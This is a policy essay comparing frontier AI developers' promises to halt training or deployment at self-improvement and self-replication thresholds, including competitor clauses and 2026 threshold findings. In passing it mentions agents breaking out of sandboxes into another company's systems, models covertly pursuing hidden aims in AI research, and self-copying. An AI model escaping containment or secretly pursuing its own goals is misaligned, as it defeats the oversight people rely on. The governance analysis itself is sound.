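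The document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators lacks the explicit halt in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not get that approval, but OpenAI does not state that training or internal use must stop. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

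### The other developers

Explicit commitments to halt were once common. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

Google DeepMind has moved towards deciding case by case what to stop. Its first framework, from May 2024, listed pausing deployment or development as a possible response if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. Under the current framework, an alert leads to a response plan, and what stops depends on the plan. The company has been stricter than most about internal use. It already reviewed safety cases (written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe)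 before public launches, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

Google DeepMind's framework has also become less clear about who approves the plan. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes an earlier version that gave examples of the bodies responsible, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The April 2026 framework mentions only an internal governance function.

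Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. Meta's was the bluntest. Under it, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the company could not reduce that risk. But the rule covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that could copy itself or build its successor would not have triggered it unless it also crossed the threshold in one of those areas.

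Microsoft included advanced autonomy among the capabilities it tracked. If it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause both development and deployment. The pause would end when its safeguards could meet the risk, which on paper makes this a better condition than OpenAI's. It has the same weakness as the Seoul promise, since Microsoft decides which risks it cannot mitigate.

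Amazon set a threshold for models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. It promised not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards. This promise applies to release, but the danger arises inside the company, where Amazon's own researchers would still be allowed to use the model.

xAI took a different approach. In its framework of August 2025 it treated loss of control largely as a problem of honesty, and set a condition for deployment: a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A model could pass this test and still be able to copy itself. xAI did say that it might temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, which is one of the few promises in any framework that concern a model already in operation.

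China's most developed rules come from a research institute, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which published a framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For models that reach the red zone, the framework calls for "suspension of development and/or deployment" until the risks have been adequately mitigated. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the framework to 18 models.

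Because the rule says "and/or", a developer can satisfy it by withholding a model from the public while continuing to train it. The condition for resuming is stricter than the wording of OpenAI's halt, because it requires the mitigation itself. The laboratory also tests for both capabilities by name, but its "uncontrolled AI R&D" covers only a model that appears to follow its developers' objectives while secretly pursuing a different one. A model that greatly sped up AI research while doing exactly what its developers wanted would not count.

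No model had reached the red zone when the laboratory finished testing in July 2025. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication, and the others were in the green. The 18 models tested included the two that the Fudan researchers had declared past the red line seven months earlier. Neither is a reasoning model, so by the laboratory's account both were in the green zone. The two verdicts rest on different definitions. Fudan counted a successful copy as a crossing, while the laboratory reserves its red lines for intolerable outcomes and also considers where a model runs and who or what poses the threat. The same two models would therefore require a response under Fudan's definition but only routine monitoring under the laboratory's.

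The laboratory cannot impose its framework on companies. Seventeen Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024. They promised measures such as safety teams, testing by simulated attackers and greater transparency, but did not name a capability at which they would stop work.

The table compares these promises. Developers often revise their frameworks, so each row gives the date of the version it describes. A dash means the developer made no explicit promise.

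| Developer | Threshold | Does release stop? | Does internal deployment stop? | Does training stop? | Who decides | Is anyone outside told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Critical self-improvement | Yes, until safeguards suffice | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "development" | Yes, until safeguards are specified | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | The public, for major deployments |
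| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tiers for loss of control | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Implied | Implied | As above | Authorities, where the law requires it |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Automated or accelerated AI research | Yes, until it approves a safety case | Large-scale use needs a safety case | Depends on the response plan | An internal governance function | Governments, as an aim, if a serious risk is unmitigated |
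| Microsoft (February 2025) | Advanced autonomy | Yes, if it cannot mitigate the risk | – | Yes, on the same condition | Executive officers or their delegates | The public, through information about the model |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Fully automated AI research | Yes, until safeguards are in place | – | – | Senior executives | The public, at launch |
| Meta (February 2025) | None for either red line | Only for weapons and cyber risks | Only for those risks; a few experts keep access | Only for those risks | A leadership team | – |
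| xAI (August 2025) | Dishonesty on a benchmark | Yes, if the model fails | – | – | Company staff responsible for each risk | Law enforcement, in an imminent catastrophe |
| Shanghai AI Lab (July 2025) | Self-replication; covert aims in AI research | Yes, or training stops instead | – | Yes, or release stops instead | – | – |

The commitments in the table are weakest on internal deployment and outside notice. Developers make most disclosures when they launch a model publicly, so a company that crossed the self-improvement threshold but kept the model for its own use might not have to publish anything. Only the Shanghai laboratory has a row that explicitly mentions self-replication.

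### Whether safeguards can be specified in advance

Developers have a reason to leave so much undecided, since nobody can specify the right safeguards for a system that does not yet exist. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its September 2026 guidelines. It described safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

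OpenAI's own experience is good evidence for this. In April 2025, OpenAI considered that a developer might address the risk from a misaligned model at the High level by establishing any one of several claims, including that a restricted computing environment, or sandbox, prevented the model from causing harm. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, IT之家 reports. A detailed Critical standard written in 2025 might well have relied on sandboxes, and a developer that followed it would then have been relying on the wrong protection.

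But while this is a reason to leave the safeguards open, a developer can stop a training run without knowing what will eventually make the model safe. It needs to know which runs to stop, who can give the order, how quickly the order must take effect and who should be told. The rule for American reactor operators is likewise to shut the reactor down first and review the cause afterwards. OpenAI has since shown that at least one of these details can be settled without knowing what the next model will be like. Its control system can cut off the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each project having its own off switch.

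A better objection to a complete halt is that it could stop safety work. Training a model to respect restrictions is further development, and so is some of the testing that would show whether the model is safe. During its pause in the summer of 2026, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back larger runs. That seems sensible, and it suggests a default that developers could publish in advance, under which large runs stop, the model does no further AI research for staff, and safety training and testing continue in isolation. A developer could still change the details when it knew more, but it would have to explain why.

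Leaving the response until after a crossing also makes it harder, even for conscientious managers, to choose a demanding standard than it would have been a year earlier. The people who write the standard will by then know how much each requirement would delay them, and they will have a finished or half-finished model and probably competitors close behind.

For self-improvement, the delay itself is a danger. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, but at the four-week pace in its own example, a year would be long enough for 13 model generations. Writing a new standard takes time even when the company considers the matter urgent. Nearly 16 weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement of the rewrite on August 18 and early December, which would have been enough for almost four generations at that pace.

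## Clauses that let a developer carry on

A developer that promises to halt may also reserve the right to carry on if its rivals don't halt. Such a competitor clause can cancel a halt even when the trigger is clear and everyone knows which safeguards are missing. Anthropic's clause began in 2023 as an exception for extreme emergencies. By 2026, whether the company promised any delay at all depended on what its rivals did. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, lets the company lower the safeguards it requires, which could end a halt early.

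### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, if Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

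At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The commentary's example, taken from the policy, is a case where a clearly bad actor's reckless scaling would probably soon cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required much less than the first. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly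 in persuading the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contained the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had treated security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights as a future requirement, but version 3.0 made it a recommendation to the industry.

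Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic still promises a delay

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both described in Appendix A. Each involves a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Neither situation concerns replication, so a model copying itself to outside computers would not by itself require the company to delay.

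Anthropic makes one promise that applies when it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which limits how long it must wait. If it were four months ahead and its rivals kept working, it would be free to resume within about four months, even without that argument.

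Anthropic's other promise is to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is, as far as it can tell, at least as good as theirs. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

Appendix A also covers individual safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

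That leaves out a close race in which at least one developer cannot show that its model is safe. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in this situation, which is arguably the most likely one in which a company would cross the self-improvement threshold. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April, Anthropic added a clarification in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause.

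Uncertainty also makes it easier for a developer to carry on, because both promises depend on good evidence about other companies. Holden Karnofsky helped devise if-then commitments and later led this rewrite as an Anthropic employee. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that it is very hard for a developer to learn how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their models are during training or internal use. He described the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions rather than a robust solution to a coordination problem.

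### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now commits to publishing its reasons for continuing. Every three to six months, it issues a risk report that must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. This includes at least any internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

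This improves on disclosure at launch, which is all that most developers promise, because a public report could cover a model that the company never released. However, the company may redact details and makes the determination itself.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies its decision partly by pointing to other developers, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

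The second replacement is a roadmap of public safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to find flaws in its own safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. By April 2, 2026, the company had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

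The third is outside review, in the limited cases already described. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive will already have approved the report by then, so a critical review could embarrass the company but would probably come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future. Karnofsky wrote that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it was set at its current level partly for lack of time.

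Together these measures give outsiders far more notice of a crossing than the 2023 policy did. None of them stops any work.

### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* concerns a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

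- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival does not mention halts. But its halt at the Critical level lasts until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so lowering that standard would let work resume sooner. The provision applies if a rival were to "develop or release" a dangerous model, so OpenAI could make the adjustment before any release. OpenAI's own summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a release.

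The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's helps prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could meet it with weak safeguards if the rival has almost none. Protection would then depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it decides whether safeguards for a release are good enough. This consideration appears in section 4.2, where none of the three conditions applies. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no formal adjustment to announce.

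### The case for carrying on

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

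Anthropic wrote in its policy that pausing alone could do harm. If a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

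Karnofsky denies that Anthropic is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a general halt but each gains by breaking it. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any unilateral pause as an opportunity. He declined to name them, which makes the claim hard to check. If he is right, those companies would not follow a pause, and it might help them raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses influence over whether everyone stops.

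Karnofsky also argues that a promise to pause would take effect while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, long before Anthropic could persuade anyone else to act. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a pause on such evidence would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist".

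The old promise also put pressure on the people assessing models, who knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could force a pause and badly damage the company. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Meeting the requirements was not realistic either. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would reach those thresholds within two years, and RAND, a research institute, had concluded that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

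The point about pressure is probably the best of these, and it applies to any developer that both makes the finding and suffers the consequences. Dropping the halt would relieve that pressure, but so would having an outside body make the finding, which would leave the halt in place.

Karnofsky thinks some circumstances might justify a developer pausing alone, and he has written a private document about them. But he doubts that anyone could define them reliably in advance.

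### The case against

One objection is that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy set clear conditions for a pause. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them.

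Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that he and colleagues had shown "pretty poor judgement" in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also held Anthropic responsible for that impression, but noted that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

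Ó hÉigeartaigh's other objection is that such clauses undermine the purpose of a commitment, which is to be reliable when circumstances are unfavourable. Competition is the main reason a developer would want to break a promise to halt. If the promise makes an exception for competition, the halt will hold mostly when the developer has little to lose by stopping.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, and to do so early rather than on the day it broke it. But he regards the result as a set of intentions rather than commitments, and expects other companies' behaviour to become an excuse for almost any risk. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold without such safeguards or was about to. He says Anthropic may now cross first. That is true in a close race, though Appendix A still promises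 a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

Williams and Freund at first reacted similarly but ended up more favourable. They agree that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think that keeping the promise and later invoking the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an open admission, backed by risk reports that cover internal models.

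They argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Those promises would have been much less of a burden than a pause. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

Some critics object to the race itself. Conitzer cites Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Restoring the old promise would probably not have satisfied him, because its exception would still have let Anthropic follow a reckless rival.

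### Whether to start when a rival might

Both sides make assumptions about how one developer's decision changes the risk from another's. Conitzer turned these assumptions into a simple game in which two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing. Each attempt also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally.

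The table gives one player's payoff, and the other's is symmetric. In the first three columns the risks add up, so two attempts cause damage of 2*r*, but in the last column a second attempt adds no damage.

| Who starts | *r* = 1/4, risks add up | *r* = 3/4, risks add up | *r* = 3/2, risks add up | *r* = 3/2, no added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
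| Only the rival | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is 1/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up better off than if neither had started. When *r* is 3/4, starting is still the better choice for each, but both finish at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 3/2 and the risks add up, neither player should start. Even if a rival has already started, following lowers a player's payoff from −3/2 to −2.

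In the last column, whether a player should start depends on what the rival does. Suppose that either every attempt at self-improvement ends in catastrophe or none does, and nobody knows which. Once a rival has started, joining in adds no danger and improves a player's payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. If the rival holds back, the player should hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both players to hold back, but it is also stable for both to start, which leaves them both worse off.

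Conitzer thinks this version comes closest to the argument that a company might as well start because others will. He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each may do so if they expect the other to. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests habit as the explanation. The neighbours used to light small, safe candles, and kept expecting each other to light candles even when only large ones were for sale.

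If developers are in a stag hunt, the default that Anthropic reversed matters a great deal. Two equally matched developers that both followed Anthropic's second version would each hold back at a threshold until they had the safeguards, unless the other went ahead without them. If neither moved first, both would hold back. Under Appendix A, neither would have promised to delay, because neither would have a clear lead or strong evidence that the other was safe. Both could then carry on, although each would have been willing to stop if the other did.

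Karnofsky would presumably reply that the rivals are not alike. Conitzer gives both players the same *r*, but the game also works if they disagree. A company that puts *r* at 1/4 will start whatever anyone else does. A cautious competitor that puts *r* at 3/2 should then join in if the damage its own attempt would add is less than 1, the benefit of starting, and stay out if it is more.

Conitzer expects the risks from different companies to add up partly, but not fully. Kaplan's argument assumes that they don't add up at all, since he described a scenario in which Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". That is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a rival already offers an unprotected model that helps to make weapons, an attacker gains little from a second one. It is much less plausible for self-improvement, because each company's systems could go wrong in their own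 way, so a second attempt may add another chance of catastrophe.

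## How developers judged the self-improvement threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had released a model that it judged not to have met the threshold. It did not announce a halt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for self-improvement, one level below the rating at which the company has promised to stop. However, OpenAI also published figures that at first sight seem to show a speed-up large enough for the higher level.

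### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic had been reporting on the pace of its research all year, and METR had twice found the reports inadequate. Anthropic concluded in its February risk report that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report in May and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

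In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's newsletter article comparing the company's documents, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), reports that METR also saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's public wording was therefore true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

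Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a registration statement. In the original filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On November 10 it removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had now determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

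In the same amendment, the company set a price range valuing it at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law probably influenced the timing more than the safety policy did, since a company can be liable to investors for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus. That liability also gives a company a reason to err towards warning too early.

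### How a company can cross a line that its newest model has not

Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card and the amendment can both be right. The company thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its researchers, which rules out the automation route. The acceleration route concerns the pace of progress across successive models, and an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. Suppose progress now runs at 1.9 times the old pace and the company expects its next few models to raise this to 2.3. The company would then have met the threshold even though no existing model had doubled the pace.

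Outsiders also learn little from a released model's card about the models a company keeps to itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5. It identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump.

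When METR included the internal models, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

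These estimates do not clearly meet Anthropic's threshold unless combined with a forecast. One of the threshold's two comparisons is with the pace expected without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.6. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives a factor of just over two. This rough calculation may understate AI's current effect, because METR thought AI's contribution had grown during the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

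The choice of measure matters more than these decimals. Anthropic's staff reported being around 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model as without AI, while the company's progress had only about doubled. By its employees' account, Anthropic would have passed a productivity threshold long before. METR gathered these answers through informal polls and interviews, so some of the objections it had raised to Anthropic's survey in May also apply to them.

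Using forecasts instead of waiting for benchmark scores lets Anthropic act before research speeds up, but it makes the finding almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and the company did not specify in its filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

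### What followed at Anthropic

Anthropic's plans for this stage were largely its published safety goals and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have taken two of the measures, monitoring all AI development and making the models harder to steal, by the time it reached the threshold. But on November 10, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and promised further reports.

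The determination probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would have to delay if it had a clear lead, but having one would be hard to reconcile with its prospectus. As thezvi reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company treats recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic would also have to delay if all its closest rivals had contained the risk, but none has publicly shown that it has done so.

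It is less clear whether the finding requires an outside review, because that rule applies to risk reports on a model past the threshold. Anthropic could argue that the next report covers no such model if it maintains that none of its existing models has crossed the threshold. The rule on publishing an analysis within 30 days has a similar gap, because it concerns a particular internal model and Anthropic named none. The policy seems to be written for a crossing by a particular model, but a trend can meet the acceleration test.

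Anthropic said in the November 2 amendment that it might also revise the policy itself to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic did not expect at the time that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

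Such a rule could require a person to approve important research decisions. It would need to specify which decisions count as important and give reviewers enough time to understand them. If researchers get through several times as much work as before, reviewers who must keep up will have much less time for each decision, and approval could easily become a formality.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the determination. It did not announce afterwards that it was withdrawing them, restricting its internal models or stopping a training run. Dario Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but the company told investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On November 5, McCandlish promised to report within weeks on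 where Anthropic stood against its policy and to introduce new safety and security measures. The first known crossing of this threshold therefore led to disclosure, a review of the policy and a promise of more safeguards, which is roughly what version 3 of the policy provides for.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High, but it is trying to build something close to the superhuman research scientist that is its leading indicator for Critical. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. A model that merely matched good human researchers would not meet the indicator. But extra safeguards are due once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and its public target date is at least a reason to ask when OpenAI should make that forecast.

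Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the change could come sooner. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, he wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027. He based this on the company's experience in mathematics, where one upgrade to the underlying model was enough for groundbreaking results to begin. He doubted that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up well enough to allow the full acceleration.

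Records of everyday use suggest that the agents are still some way from replacing scientists. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that real research work is messier than benchmarks and that AI completes much shorter tasks in it. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success in internal use grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. That is good evidence against a superhuman scientist in 2026, but weaker evidence against faster research, because many agents working on short tasks could also speed it up.

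Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches the acceleration level only after progress has sped up compared with historical rates. This makes a crossing hard to detect in a safety report written at launch, which can cover only the effects of earlier internal use. The main effects may come months later. For Gemini 4 Argon, outsiders depend largely on the company's own account.

The answer also depends on which past period Google DeepMind uses as its baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A company that compared itself with the years before that date could report that its rate of progress had nearly doubled, even if it was moving no faster than the industry has since.

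### Seven times faster and one fifth of the time

Pachocki's post also included OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

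In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up in model generations compared with 2024, sustained for several months. METR's figure is higher than fivefold, and the faster decline has lasted for much of the year, which raises the question of whether OpenAI has already crossed its threshold.

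The figures can't be used to settle that question. One reason is that they measure loss, and a fall in loss is not the same as a model generation. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and other later training. OpenAI's own example of a generation, the step from o1 to o3, falls within that period, so it might hardly have shown up in the loss. OpenAI also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that as models approach it, smaller falls will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

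The flat stretch also inflates the comparison, because when loss has barely moved for years, even a modest fall is a large multiple of the earlier rate. A baseline of 2024 alone might give a multiple far above seven. For capabilities, 2024 is an awkward baseline because progress sped up during the year. By Epoch AI's estimate, five times the pace after April 2024 is about 9.5 times the pace before it. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve may be an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

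The indicator requires that a model cause the improvement, so the cause matters most. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If automation accounts for just under half of the sixfold increase over the old rate, loss would have fallen at about four times the old rate without it. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.75, short of even a doubling.

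| Measure or threshold | Speed | Compared with | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, estimated by METR | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's pace before October 2025 | Most of the speed-up; best guess 80% |
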